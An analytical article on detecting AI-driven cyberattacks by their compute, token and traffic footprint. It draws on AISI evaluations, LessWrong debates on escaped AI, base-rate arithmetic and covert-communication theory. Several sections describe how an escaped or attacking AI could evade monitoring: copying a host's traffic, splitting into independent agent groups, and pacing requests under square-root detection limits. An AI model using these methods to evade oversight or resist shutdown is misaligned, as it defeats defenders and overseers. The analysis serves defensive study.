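# Detecting AI-driven attacks by their computing and communication footprint, and how attackers can hide in ordinary activity

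## The claim that AI attacks give themselves away, and the reply

An AI-driven attack is an intrusion into a computer system in which an AI model chooses and carries out most of the steps. The model needs computing power to run, exchanges messages with the program that directs it, and acts on its target over a network. The computing used, requests made, data sent, and actions taken on the target can all be measured, and together they make up the attack's footprint. Some writers on AI risk hold that a capable AI would leave a footprint so large that defenders could hardly miss it. Others reply that the footprint is small compared with the other activity in data centres and on networks, and that an attacker can make it look ordinary.

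AI attacks leave real traces that are hard to avoid, but a trace helps a defender only if someone who can see it can also tell it from harmless activity. The size of the footprint therefore matters less than both sides tend to assume. Detection also depends on who is watching, what they can compare the trace with, and how much speed the attacker will give up to look normal.

### One intrusion from end to end

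In a hypothetical case, simpler than most real ones, an attacker wants an online shop's customer records. Instead of doing the work by hand, the attacker sets up an agent, which is a language model that uses tools in a loop. A small controlling program sends the model a description of the goal, runs the command the model returns, and sends back the result. The model then responds with another command, and the cycle repeats, perhaps hundreds of times.

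Most of the computing happens where the model runs. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about four characters of English, and each token takes some calculation. Running a trained model to get output is called inference. Training, the process that produces the model, takes far more computing, but this attacker doesn't need to do any. For inference, the attacker can open an account with a model provider, a company that runs a model on its own machines and sells access to it. The attacker can also download an open-weight model, whose files are available to anyone, and run it privately on machines that the attacker owns, rents or has broken into. Some attackers instead use someone else's paid or self-hosted language model without permission, which security researchers call LLMjacking.

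Each turn of the loop is one request to the model. If a provider runs the model, the request crosses the internet, normally encrypted, so the companies that carry it cannot read it. They can still see the metadata, meaning the sizes, times, directions and destinations of messages. Controlling programs commonly resend the earlier turns with the newest result, so the requests tend to get longer as the job goes on, unless the program trims them.

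Once the agent finds a way into the shop's web server, the attacker needs a command channel to send orders to the server and get results back (also called "command and control", or C2). This channel connects the controlling program to the shop's server and is separate from the requests that the program exchanges with the model. If the controlling program runs on the attacker's own machine, its requests to the model never cross the shop's network, so the shop has no AI traffic to look for. Both kinds of traffic cross the shop's network only if the attacker installs the controlling program inside that network.

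On the server, the agent lists files, tries credentials, queries the database and copies the records out. A human intruder would do the same kinds of things, probably more slowly.

### Four places to watch from

No single party sees all of this. Four observers each hold a part of it.

| Observer | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| The model provider | The account, the number of tokens, and the text of requests and answers | Events on the target, except where the controlling program sends them back to the model; anything at all, if the model runs elsewhere |
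| The owner of the machines that run the model or the controlling program | Load on the chips, power use, running programs, the bill | The purpose of the work, if the owner rents the machines out and does not inspect them |
| The network operator | Metadata of the traffic it carries | The content of encrypted messages |
| The target | Logins, commands, file and database access, outgoing data | The model, unless the controlling program runs inside the target's network |

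An attacker can remove some of these observers. Using an open-weight model removes the provider, and running it on the attacker's own machines also removes any outside owner of the hardware. Buying access from a provider avoids the need to find hardware, but it gives the provider a written record of the attack, which it may read. If the access is stolen, the record is under an innocent customer's name, and that customer may discover the misuse from the bill. The target is the only observer the attacker cannot remove, because the attack has to interact with its systems.

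### The case that someone will notice

Set out as premises, the detection claim runs like this:

1. An AI capable of carrying out a serious attack needs a lot of computing.
2. An attacker who spreads that computing over many machines must move a lot of data between them.
3. Observers can measure both the computing and the data.
4. Therefore somebody will see the attack.

The argument took shape on internet forums. It concerned an AI that had escaped its makers' control and needed computers to run on, a rather different attacker from the one in the online shop. The obvious place for it to run was a botnet, a network of compromised machines under one controller. In 2014 Katja Grace posted *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, asking readers on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute how an AI on an internet-connected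 computer might come to control physical resources. One commenter objected that computing power is not interchangeable, because graphics chips are worthless for many applications and most algorithms do not split easily into a million pieces that can run without exchanging data.

Sceptics elsewhere on the forum added that spreading itself attracts attention. Any one method of breaking in works on only some machines, so an AI trying to take over thousands would have to try many more. Some of those would be honeypots, decoy machines with no legitimate users, so any visit to one is suspicious.

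These points support two different conclusions. One is that an AI cannot run well on a scattered botnet. The other is that it can, but its traffic will be conspicuous. The comment about splitting algorithms by itself supports only the first. *Defense Against The Super-Worms*, a later forum post, disputes that conclusion. It predicts that attackers will soon run large models across botnets, because developers have already trained models on machines distributed around the world. This is a forecast, and going from willing participants in a training project to hijacked home computers is a large step. Even if the forecast proves right, such attacks might still be detectable, depending on how much traffic they produce. A model split across many machines has to pass intermediate results between them, and that traffic would be a trace that an attack with a rented model does not leave.

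The larger difficulty is that the second premise doesn't hold for the intruder in the online shop. A model provider's customer doesn't need to spread computing across other machines, because the heavy calculation runs in a purpose-built data centre alongside other customers' jobs, and only text goes in and out. The first premise is also ambiguous, since "a lot of computing" could mean the enormous amount used to train a model or the much smaller amount used for inference in one attack. Running the attack leaves traces only of the inference.

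The claim that AI attacks give themselves away therefore seems strongest when the AI must find computers to run on, or when the operation keeps growing. Ten thousand agents make more requests than one, need more accounts or machines, and give observers more chances to catch a mistake. The claim is harder to support for a single intrusion that uses a model someone else runs.

### The reply

The opposing argument starts from the observer's side:

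1. To detect an attack, an observer needs a contrast between the attack and the baseline, the normal level and pattern of activity against which a detector compares.
2. Ordinary AI use is large and growing, so long runs of model requests, busy chips and automated traffic are part of the baseline.
3. An attacker can choose, within limits, how the attack looks: when it runs, how fast, through which services and in what volume.
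4. Therefore an attack can leave measurable traces and still go unnoticed.

An early version appears in the same 2014 thread, *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, where one commenter supposed that governments already knew of the danger and were monitoring for it, and asked what an escaped AI would then do. The commenter suggested that it could keep to a group of computers too small for the monitors to catch, take over machines as fast as possible and hope to disarm the response, or pass for an ordinary botnet of the sort that mines Bitcoin or steals bank passwords. The commenter thought the botnet disguise plausible because hardly anyone was alarmed when yet another botnet of a million computers was discovered. Intelligence agencies might in principle keep a list of every botnet and spot a new one, but the commenter considered this technically very difficult, and analyzing new malware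 took a lot of skilled people's time.

An AI that hid among criminal botnets would still be a target, because defenders hunt botnets and sometimes dismantle them. The disguise would draw a routine response instead of an emergency one, which would help the AI only as long as the routine response was slow or weak.

*The security threat of AI-enabled cyberattacks* (Aksela, Marchal and colleagues, 2022), a study by the security company WithSecure for the Finnish transport and communications agency Traficom, gives a more detailed account of hiding. It describes hypothetical malware that copies the habits of its host. The malware first lies dormant and watches the machine's traffic to learn which protocols and destinations are common and when the machine is busiest. Its command channel then follows the same pattern, and it limits the data it steals at any time to what the machine would typically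 be sending. Little would stand out to a network operator who sees only metadata, or to a target who watches for unusual volumes.

The example shows a gap in detectors that rely on traffic volume and timing. It does not show how often such malware would succeed, because nobody in the example builds it or runs it against a real detector. The scheme also depends on a newly registered web address that resembles one the host already visits, which a defender could notice by checking the age of addresses as well as their popularity. The example uses AI only to help hide the attack by sorting traffic into groups, which takes very little computing. An attacker who used a language model to run the whole attack would also have to hide the model's computing and requests, which the example does not address.

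Aksela and colleagues list other ways AI might reduce an attack's footprint. Attackers could make fewer attempts on the target if AI better predicted its weaknesses, and spend less time inside it if AI sped up their work. Malware that makes its own decisions would need fewer outside orders, so the command channel would carry less traffic or none. They acknowledge that there were only a few practical examples of AI built into malware when they wrote, and that much of the discussion of autonomous malware was conjecture.

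The methods on their list are also harder to combine than they seem. If the malware makes its own decisions instead of relying on a distant server, the command channel shrinks, but the computing moves onto the victim's machine, where the victim can measure it. That hardly matters for a simple sorting algorithm but could matter a good deal for a large language model. Imitating normal traffic also slows the attack. The malware in the Finnish example watches for a long period, then steals data no faster than the host's normal traffic allows. If that host sends two gigabytes on a typical day and the attacker adds only a tenth of that, stealing 100 gigabytes would take 500 days. An attacker who wants the data sooner has to depart further from the baseline.

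The third premise of the reply therefore holds only if the attacker gives something up, and how much depends on the job. A few stolen passwords will fit inside almost any machine's ordinary traffic, but a company's entire archive may not. Hiding from one observer may also fail to hide the attack from another. For example, timing traffic to match a shop's busy hours does not change the model provider's records.

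### Existing, distinguishable, and acted on in time

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one: that an attack leaves traces, that someone can tell those traces from normal activity, and that someone acts on them in time to matter.

An AI attack almost certainly leaves traces. In the shop example, the provider can count tokens, the network operator can record connections and the shop can record logins, though any of them may fail to keep the records or never look at them. Where the premises of the detection claim hold, they show only that traces exist. The argument omits the steps needed to get from there to "somebody will see the attack".

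The reply rests on the difficulty of telling the traces apart from normal activity. Part of this difficulty is statistical and depends on the base rate, the share of all observed activity that is malicious. When that share is tiny, even a good detector may produce mostly false positives, harmless activity that it flags as an attack. The observer's task is also ambiguous. The shop needs to separate an intruder from its customers and staff, and it matters little to the shop whether the intruder is a person or a model. Someone watching for escaped AI systems has to separate AI-driven intrusions from human ones, which may look much the same from the target. The botnet disguise of 2014 hides the AI's involvement but not the intrusion itself.

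For the same reason, a lack of reported cases is weak evidence that there are none. *We need (a lot) more rogue agent honeypots* makes this point about AI agents running outside anyone's control, one of which might already be active without anyone knowing. The honeypots it calls for don't require a better detector. They are decoys with almost no legitimate traffic, so even a faint trace stands out. But an attacker with one chosen target may never touch a decoy.

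Even after a detector raises an alert, somebody has to read it, believe it, and have the authority to close the account or disconnect the server in time. The observer best placed to detect the attack may not be able to stop it. A provider can cut off the model but cannot remove an intruder from the shop's server, and the shop can do the reverse. The time available also varies with the attack. If the agent copies the shop's records within an hour, a detector that needs a day of traffic will be too late to protect them, though that traffic may be very useful to investigators afterwards.

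## How much computing and data an AI-run attack uses

Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of an AI-driven attack's footprint. The amount of computing depends mainly on the model's size and the number of tokens it processes.

### An estimate for one attack

A language model consists mostly of parameters, numbers that its developers set by training it. For each token, the hardware multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running total. Many large models use only some of their parameters on any one token, and only these active parameters count. The standard rule for inference follows:

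operations ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

An operation here is one addition or multiplication (a "floating-point operation").

Suppose, for illustration, that an attack uses 100 million tokens on a model with 50 billion active parameters. The rule gives 2 × (5 × 10^10) × 10^8, or 10^19 operations. One accelerator, the kind of chip data centres use for AI, might sustain 3 × 10^14 operations a second, so it would finish the work in about 9 hours. At four bytes per token, the text would take up about 400 MB, which is often less than the size of an hour of high-definition video.

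Training the same model on 10 trillion tokens would take about 3 × 10^24 operations, using the common rule of six operations per parameter per token. That is 300,000 times as many operations as the attack.

The estimate could be well off in either direction. The assumed speed is realistic only for a chip that handles many requests at once. A model writes one token at a time, and a chip serving a single agent spends most of that time fetching parameters from memory. Providers avoid this waste by processing many customers' requests together, but an attacker running one agent on private hardware can't. If the attacker's chip reached only a twentieth of the assumed speed, the 9 hours would become nearly 8 days. The attacker may also need more than one chip. A model with 50 billion active parameters might have 500 billion in total, and storing them at one byte each would take seven accelerators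 with 80 GB of memory apiece.

The rule also omits attention, the step in which the model compares each new token with earlier ones. In a model with 60 layers that represents each token as 8,000 numbers, comparing one token with 100,000 earlier ones takes about 2 × 10^11 operations, twice as many as the parameters account for. Some models need far fewer because they compare each token with only part of the earlier text.

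Repeated text probably has a larger effect, and it lowers the estimate. Because the controlling program resends earlier turns, the model has already processed most of the tokens in a long run. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests that average 100,000 tokens, of which only 2,000 are new each time. The total is 100 million tokens, but only 2 million are new. Providers commonly cache the intermediate results for repeated text instead of recalculating them. With perfect caching, and not counting attention, the work falls to 2 × 10^17 operations, or about 11 minutes on the same chip.

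Caching reduces network traffic much less than it reduces computing. Unless the provider stores the conversation, the program still has to send the full text every time, so traffic may stay at 400 MB even when computing falls fiftyfold.

An attacker might run a thousand such attacks at once. Without caching, these would take 10^22 operations. Spread over four and a half days, that would keep about 86 accelerators busy, or eleven of the eight-chip servers that cloud companies commonly rent out. The text would total 400 GB, an average of about 1 MB a second, which a good home internet connection could carry.

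### Token counts from simulated attacks

The figure of 100 million tokens is based on tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which an attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) describes attempts with a budget of 100 million tokens each. Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

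A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10, again with up to 100 million tokens each.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), which includes results from the same simulated network, specifies that these budgets count input, output and reasoning tokens. Reasoning tokens are the working notes a model writes before it answers. In the paper's own experiments, when the running text passed 130,000 tokens, the controlling program replaced earlier turns with a summary written by the model. This context compaction lets an agent keep working after it would otherwise run out of room. It also keeps each request from growing without limit, which limits the footprint of a long attack.

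A budget is the maximum number of tokens a run can use, and a successful run may use far fewer. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) reports that no model finished the simulated attack with a budget under 30 million tokens. A completed attack of this kind therefore seems to take between 30 million and 100 million tokens with the models tested.

Failed attempts also add to an attack's footprint. If 3 in 10 attempts succeed and every attempt uses its full token budget, the attacker uses about 330 million tokens per success. At 6 in 10, the figure falls to about 170 million. Irregular, a security company that ran tests alongside AISI, calculates the cost per success the same way, dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. On a real network, though, an attacker may not get ten attempts, because the first failure could alert the target.

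Smaller jobs need far fewer tokens. AISI also gives models narrow exercises, such as finding and exploiting one weakness in a program. On the six exercises that AISI expected to take a human expert eight hours or more, Mythos Preview succeeded every time with no more than 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GPT-5.5 did so on five of the six. AISI's July analysis found that an agent's token use grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person would need. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. This relationship applies to the successful runs that used the fewest tokens, and individual tasks vary widely from it, as the eight-hour exercises show.

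The table applies the earlier formula to these amounts. The operation counts and times assume the illustrative model with 50 billion active parameters, because Anthropic and OpenAI have not published their models' sizes. A model with ten times as many active parameters would need ten times the computing but no more text.

| Job | Tokens | Operations | Time on one accelerator | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
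| One narrow exercise at AISI's low limit | 2.5 million | 2.5 × 10^17 | 14 minutes | 10 MB |
| Simulated network attack, smallest budget that sufficed | 30 million | 3 × 10^18 | 2.8 hours | 120 MB |
| Simulated network attack, full budget | 100 million | 10^19 | 9.3 hours | 400 MB |
| A thousand full-budget attacks | 100 billion | 10^22 | 386 days | 400 GB |

Real attacks could differ a lot from these. AISI's agents started with access to the network, faced no active defenders, and were not penalized for setting off alarms. An agent that had to gain access itself or work around security software would probably need more tokens, while one that found a password in a public file might need very few.

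The numbers will also change over time. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved the cybersecurity exercises within their reach using fewer output tokens than older models did. However, AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. Even so, the trend suggests that the footprint of any particular attack will tend to shrink, while attackers also become able to attempt longer attacks with larger footprints.

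### What an attempt costs

Spending also leaves a trace, because someone receives a bill. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Breunig, 2026) put the cost of each Mythos Preview attempt at $12,500.

The estimate is much too high because, as Crosley (2026) points out in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, it applies the model's output price of $125 per million tokens to all 100 million tokens, although input tokens cost only $25 per million. At the input price, the total would be $2,500, and discounts for cached text would lower it further. Crosley also reports the prices AISI published in July 2026 for a 100-million-token run on the simulated networks. A run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, two older Anthropic models. Two open-weight models cost less, with GLM-5.2 at an estimated $46 and DeepSeek V4-Pro at $1.19. None of these models finished the attack, so the figures don't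 show what a successful attack would cost.

The $85 figure works out to 85 cents per million tokens, while the list price for input to the Opus models was $5. Most of the tokens must have been billed at a steep discount, probably because they were repeated text that had been cached. With the same discount, a Mythos Preview run would cost roughly $425, since that model's price is five times that of Opus.

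AISI's narrower exercises cost even less. With a limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026). A business that already pays for AI services could easily overlook a charge of that size.

### One attack beside everything else

Google said in October 2025 that its products were processing more than 1.3 quadrillion (1.3 × 10^15) tokens a month. That is about 500 million tokens a second, so an attack using 100 million tokens would equal a fifth of a second of Google's volume. A thousand such attacks spread over four and a half days would together make up about one in every 2,000 tokens Google processed in that time. Google's volume has very likely grown since October 2025, which would make the share smaller.

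The comparison shows that an attack would not cause a visible surge in the world's use of AI, or even in a large provider's total. But a provider also keeps records for each account, and 100 million tokens in a day is a lot for someone who uses a chatbot for everyday tasks such as planning meals.

Token use this high is less unusual for a software developer. McFadyen and colleagues estimate that published tests on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of realistic programming tasks, allow up to about 16 million tokens per task. In another test that AISI cites, in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, one model used up to a billion tokens. A developer who leaves several coding agents running can therefore use as many tokens as an attacker. Both also produce long runs of requests in which a model issues commands and reads the results. Token counts alone would distinguish an attack from casual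 use, but not from this kind of development work.

### A model spread over hijacked home computers

The sceptics on LessWrong doubted that a model could run well on a botnet, or expected its traffic to reveal it. We can test both claims with the same kind of arithmetic.

The attacker needs the model's files, which in practice probably means using an open-weight model. Open-weight models are no longer far behind closed ones. AISI found in July 2026 that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

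A large model does not fit on one home computer, but its layers run in sequence, so an attacker could put the first few on one machine, the next few on a second, and so on. Each machine passes its intermediate result to the next. If the model represents each token as about 8,000 two-byte numbers, each transfer carries about 16 KB per token, which is about 4,000 times the roughly four bytes of text the token stands for.

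When the model generates text, network delay limits its speed more than the amount of data does. It cannot begin the next token until the previous one has passed through every machine. With ten boundaries between machines and 50 milliseconds to cross each, a token takes at least half a second, so the model can add at most 2 tokens a second to one sequence of text. At that rate, the traffic across each boundary is 32 KB a second, less than a video call uses.

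When reading a prompt, the machines can process all its tokens in bulk, so the delay matters little, but the amount of data is large. A 100,000-token prompt requires sending 1.6 GB across each boundary, which takes about 11 minutes over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second. If the agent had to process its whole context again at every turn, an attack of 100 million tokens would require sending 1.6 TB across each boundary, and the transfers alone would take more than a week.

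Caching also reduces this traffic, because if each machine keeps its intermediate results, only the data for new tokens has to cross each boundary. In the earlier example, with 2 million new tokens, the traffic falls to 32 GB per boundary, which a home user who uploads videos might also send. If the model writes half of those tokens at 2 a second, it needs almost 6 days, so the attack would be slow but possible. The attacker would also have to cope with people switching off their computers, which would lose the results cached on them.

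Ten boundaries between machines may be an underestimate. A model that occupies 500 GB would need about 42 machines if each had 12 GB of graphics memory free. Crossing the 41 boundaries between them would slow output to about one token every two seconds. The attacker could recover some speed by using a small model on one machine to predict several tokens ahead, which the large model would then check in one pass.

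*Petals* (Borzunov et al., 2022) describes a system that splits large models across volunteers' computers over the internet. The system ran BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, on consumer graphics cards at about one token a second. This shows that the calculation can be split, contrary to what some sceptics supposed. It does not show that anyone could keep such a system running on hijacked machines, because the volunteers had installed the software and wanted it to work.

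The arithmetic does rule out a fast, large-scale operation of this type. A pool of machines can get around the delay by working on many sequences at once, but the data they send grows in proportion. A hundred agents writing at 2 tokens a second each would send about 26 megabits a second across every boundary between machines, before counting anything they read. Many home connections could not upload that much, and their owners might notice their calls and games stuttering. An attacker using scattered home computers can keep traffic modest only by running a small number of slow agents.

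None of this applies to a small model that fits on a single machine, because it can run without sending data between machines. It hardly applies to servers in one data centre either, where the delay between machines is usually below a millisecond and a link that carries 1 GB a second would move the 100,000-token prompt in under two seconds. An attacker who hijacks or rents a few well-equipped servers there gets much better performance than one with a scattered botnet. The heavy traffic also stays inside the data centre, so the detection claim holds best for attackers with the worst hardware.

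### When the operation keeps growing

A single intrusion is hard to detect from its computing and data use unless the observer can also see the account or the target. Even a campaign of a thousand intrusions uses little computing, at 86 accelerators for less than a week. The campaign is exposed mainly because it touches up to a thousand targets, each with its own logs, and because its 100 billion tokens have to go through accounts or machines that somebody owns.

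A population of AI agents that copy themselves and keep running is the case closest to the original forum argument. If 10,000 agents each used 100 million tokens a day, they would occupy almost 3,900 accelerators around the clock on the illustrative model, without caching. At $85 per 100 million tokens, they would cost $850,000 a day. At the DeepSeek price they would cost about $12,000 a day, but that model could not finish AISI's simulated attack. Either way, the agents would have to keep earning, stealing or hijacking enough to cover the cost for as long as they ran.

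People who expect defenders to catch a large population of AI agents argue that using more agents makes an attack more likely to be noticed. If each agent had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being noticed on a given day, and the chances were independent, a lone agent would have about a 0.3% chance of being noticed in a month. With 10,000 agents, the chance of at least one being noticed on the first day would be about 63%.

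In that calculation, however, "noticed" means that someone finds one agent, which does not remove the rest. The agents could divide into groups with separate accounts, suppliers and methods. A hundred groups of 100 agents would need about 39 accelerators each, or five eight-chip servers, which is no more than a small AI company might rent. Some suppliers do little to check who their customers are. If investigators shut down one group, the others could carry on, much as some criminal networks survive the arrest of individual members.

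How well this works depends on how independent the groups are. Copies of one model are likely to make similar mistakes and write similar tools, so investigators could use what they learn from the first group to find others. Making the groups differ takes effort, and so does replacing lost ones. If defenders removed 2% of the agents each day while the survivors added 3%, the population would double in about 70 days. If defenders removed 4%, it would halve in about the same time.

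Exposure is therefore more likely to limit an AI population's growth than to allow its eradication. A population large enough to compete with major companies for accelerators would be hard to miss, because it would need a noticeable part of the supply. A few hundred agents on rented servers would be easy to miss, because their computing use would look much like anyone else's.

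## When a small signal can be told from ordinary activity

An observer can sometimes find a very small footprint by watching for long enough, but can also overlook an obvious one when there are too many alarms. Detection depends on how rare attacks are, how much ordinary activity varies, and how precisely the observer knows the normal level of that activity.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company's servers handle 1,000,000 sessions a day, and 10 of them are malicious. A session is one user's visit from login to logout. A detector flags 99% of malicious sessions and 0.1% of harmless ones. On an average day, it flags 9.9 malicious sessions and about 1,000 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks, is about 1%.

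The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem:

precision = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

The same detector would have a precision of 99.9% in a laboratory test where half the sessions were malicious. Accuracy figures from such tests, including tests of software that recognises AI agents by their traffic, mean little without a realistic base rate.

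The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson applied this argument to security in 1999. His fuller version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), uses the example of a small office network that logs 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 harmless events, about 66% of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, about 2% would be real. Missing some intrusions mattered much less. At the lower false-positive rate, cutting detection from 100% to 70% reduced the share of real alarms only from 66% to 58%. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit what a detector can do more than missed attacks do.

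He also compared his requirement with published tests. Detectors that looked for unusual behaviour had false-positive rates far above what he required, while some that looked for known signs of particular attacks came close to meeting it. Those products are long obsolete, but the difference still matters because an attacker who imitates normal users tries to leave no known signs. The defender then has to rely more on detecting unusual behaviour, which tends to produce more false alarms.

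An alarm with a precision of 1% can still be useful. It raises the chance that a session is malicious from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100. Whether that helps depends on what the company does next. If an analyst spends ten minutes on each of the day's 1,010 alarms, the company needs about 21 analysts working eight-hour days. If it only asks the flagged users to log in again, it bothers one harmless user in a thousand, which many companies would accept. But it could not reasonably close 1,000 innocent accounts a day. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes rules for how long to wait before responding, as a middle course between acting on every alarm and ignoring them all.

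The calculation so far judges each event separately, but waiting can help because an observer can combine evidence from many events. Axelsson acknowledged that an intruder posing as a legitimate user might affect many more records than his example assumed, and an AI agent may make hundreds of requests.

### What waiting reveals

Suppose a service normally receives 10,000 requests an hour, and an attacker adds 100. If the normal requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, the hourly count follows a Poisson distribution. Its standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) is the square root of the expected count, which here is √10,000, or 100. The attacker has therefore added one standard deviation, and chance alone produces an excess at least that large in about one hour in six.

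Over T hours, the attacker adds 100T requests, while the standard deviation of ordinary activity grows only to 100√T. The excess is therefore √T standard deviations, or 3 after 9 hours and 5 after 25. An observer who raises an alarm at 3 would get a false one in about one 9-hour period in 740. One service can tolerate that, but a provider that checks 100,000 accounts would get about 135 false alarms per period. A threshold of 5 nearly eliminates false alarms, but the observer has to wait about a day.

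All of this assumes that the observer knows the normal rate is exactly 10,000 requests an hour. If the estimate is typically off by 5%, or 500 requests an hour, and the error persists, the attacker's 100 requests an hour are smaller than the error. Both totals grow in proportion to time, so watching for longer does not reveal the attack by volume alone.

| Hours watched | 100 extra requests an hour, baseline known exactly | 100 extra an hour, baseline uncertain by 5% | 3,600 extra an hour, baseline uncertain by 5% |
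|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 7.1 |
| 9 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 7.2 |
| 25 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 7.2 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.2 | 7.2 |

The table gives the excess in standard deviations, which include the uncertainty about the baseline. The attacker in the last column adds one request a second and stands out within the first hour despite that uncertainty. An observer who is unsure of the baseline can therefore still detect a fast attack, but a slow one can stay hidden indefinitely.

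Detection depends heavily on whether the 5% error persists. If the normal rate instead varied by 5% independently each hour, the variations would average out, and the excess would reach 3 standard deviations after about ten days. Real traffic probably falls between these two cases. An observer can learn daily and weekly patterns because they repeat, but a new product or a growing customer base can permanently change the normal rate.

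An observer can reduce the error by measuring the baseline before the attack starts. When 18 hours of suspect traffic are compared with 18 hours of clean traffic, the excess reaches 3 standard deviations, provided that the true baseline rate hasn't changed between the two periods. The baseline period must also contain no malicious activity. Axelsson warned that an attacker might teach a self-learning detector to accept malicious activity as normal, and the activity of an intruder who arrived before the measurements began would already be included in the baseline.

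### The square-root law

Information theorists have worked out how much someone can hide in random variation. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) considers a sender, Alice, who wants to radio a message to Bob without a warden, Willie, learning that she has sent anything. Willie can raise a false alarm when Alice is silent, or miss her when she transmits. If he ignored his measurements and guessed, the probabilities of these two errors would add up to 1. Alice is hidden if the sum stays above 1 − ε, where ε is a small number she chooses.

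The result is a square-root law. Over n uses of the channel, Alice can reliably send a number of bits proportional to √n and stay hidden. If her message grows faster than that, then as n increases, either Willie will almost certainly detect her or Bob won't be able to read the message. This is because, as in the request example, the total noise over n uses varies by an amount proportional to √n, and Alice can hide only about that much extra power. Given four times as long, she can send only twice as much, so her average rate falls towards zero.

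The proof assumes that the noise is Gaussian (it follows a bell curve), independent from moment to moment, and of constant power. Alice and Bob share a secret in advance. Willie knows how strong the noise is and how Alice's method works, but not the secret.

*Fundamental Limits of Covert Packet Insertion* (Soltani, Goeckel and colleagues, 2019) proved a version for network traffic. Alice adds extra packets to a Poisson stream whose average rate, λ, both she and Willie know. She stays hidden over a period T if she adds packets at an average rate of no more than ε√(2λ/T), or about ε√(2λT) in total. For the service with 10,000 requests an hour and ε = 0.1, this allows about 69 extra requests in a day, or about 1,320 in a year in which ordinary users send almost 88 million. An observer who initially thought an attack as likely as not would be right at most 55% of the time.

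At that standard, an agent that needs 1,000 requests would have to spread them over 5,000 hours, or about seven months. Few attackers need so strong a guarantee. Sending the same requests in one hour would add ten standard deviations to the total, but spreading them over 100 hours would add only one, which wouldn't persuade anyone by itself.

The square-root law also applies to computing. Sahithi, Yardi and Ravi (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Covert queueing under Busy-Period Observations*, modelled a server whose operator is supposed to serve only one customer but secretly runs extra jobs. After each busy period, the customer learns either how many jobs the server completed or how long it was busy. In either case, the number of extra jobs the operator can hide is proportional to the square root of the number of busy periods. The model resembles an AI server on which someone runs unauthorised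 work, although a real owner could often inspect the jobs directly.

The limit changes when Willie doesn't know the background noise exactly. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (Sobers, Bash and colleagues, 2016) describes earlier results in which this uncertainty let Alice send an amount proportional to n instead of √n. Willie could restore the square-root limit by measuring the noise during quiet periods. The paper adds a jammer, a separate transmitter that changes its power at random without knowing whether Alice is sending. Willie can then no longer use quiet periods to predict later noise, and Alice can keep sending at constant power whatever detector he uses.

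Uncertainty still limits how much Alice can send. *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (2016) finds that she can send at a constant rate with a low chance of detection, but that this rate falls to zero as the chance of detection she will accept falls to zero. This matches the table, where an uncertainty of 5% hides an attacker who adds 1% to the traffic but not one who adds 36%. Ordinary AI use may well act like the jammer, since its volume shifts whenever customers adopt a new tool or start a large project.

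### How far the analogy with intrusions goes

The theory fits best when an observer can count messages but can't tell who sent them or what they contain. A network operator watching encrypted traffic is roughly in that position, but the target of an attack often knows more. Soltani and colleagues assume that Willie, the observer, cannot authenticate packets, whereas a company may know that an employee is on leave when somebody logs in with her password. One such login can expose an intruder however little traffic follows, so keeping traffic within the limit set by the square-root law doesn't protect against this kind of detection.

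The analogy also fails for the model provider, in a way that favours the attacker. Any transmission from Alice is a violation, whereas a provider's customers are supposed to send requests. Bash, Goeckel and colleagues (2015) point out in *Hiding Information in Noise* that when the warden permits transmissions, hidden communication can continue at a constant rate. An attacker with an ordinary account only has to hide the purpose of the requests. A new account also has no history, so the provider has to compare it with other customers, who vary widely.

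Some command channels avoid the limit because they add no messages. According to *Covert Communications on Renewal Packet Channels* (2016), a sender who can delay existing packets can encode information in the gaps between them, and the amount of hidden information can grow in proportion to the traffic. Each gap carries little information, so the method is better for sending short commands than stolen databases.

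An attacker can also divide the work among many streams. The law's limit applies to each stream separately, so an attacker who uses 100 similar streams can hide 100 times as much if a different observer watches each one. If a single observer adds the streams together, the attacker can hide only ten times as much, because the random variation in the total grows by a factor of √100, or 10. A provider can pool its own accounts, but an attacker who uses several providers benefits if those providers don't share records.

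Real intruders are also less well informed than Alice, who knows the normal rate of the stream she is joining. An intruder new to a network has to learn what is normal there, which can require activity that someone might notice.

### What an attacker gives up by going slowly

An attacker who wants to hide ten times as many requests in one stream has to take 100 times as long. The attacker then loses much of the speed that made AI attractive, and defenders get more time to change passwords, replace machines and patch the weakness that let the attacker in.

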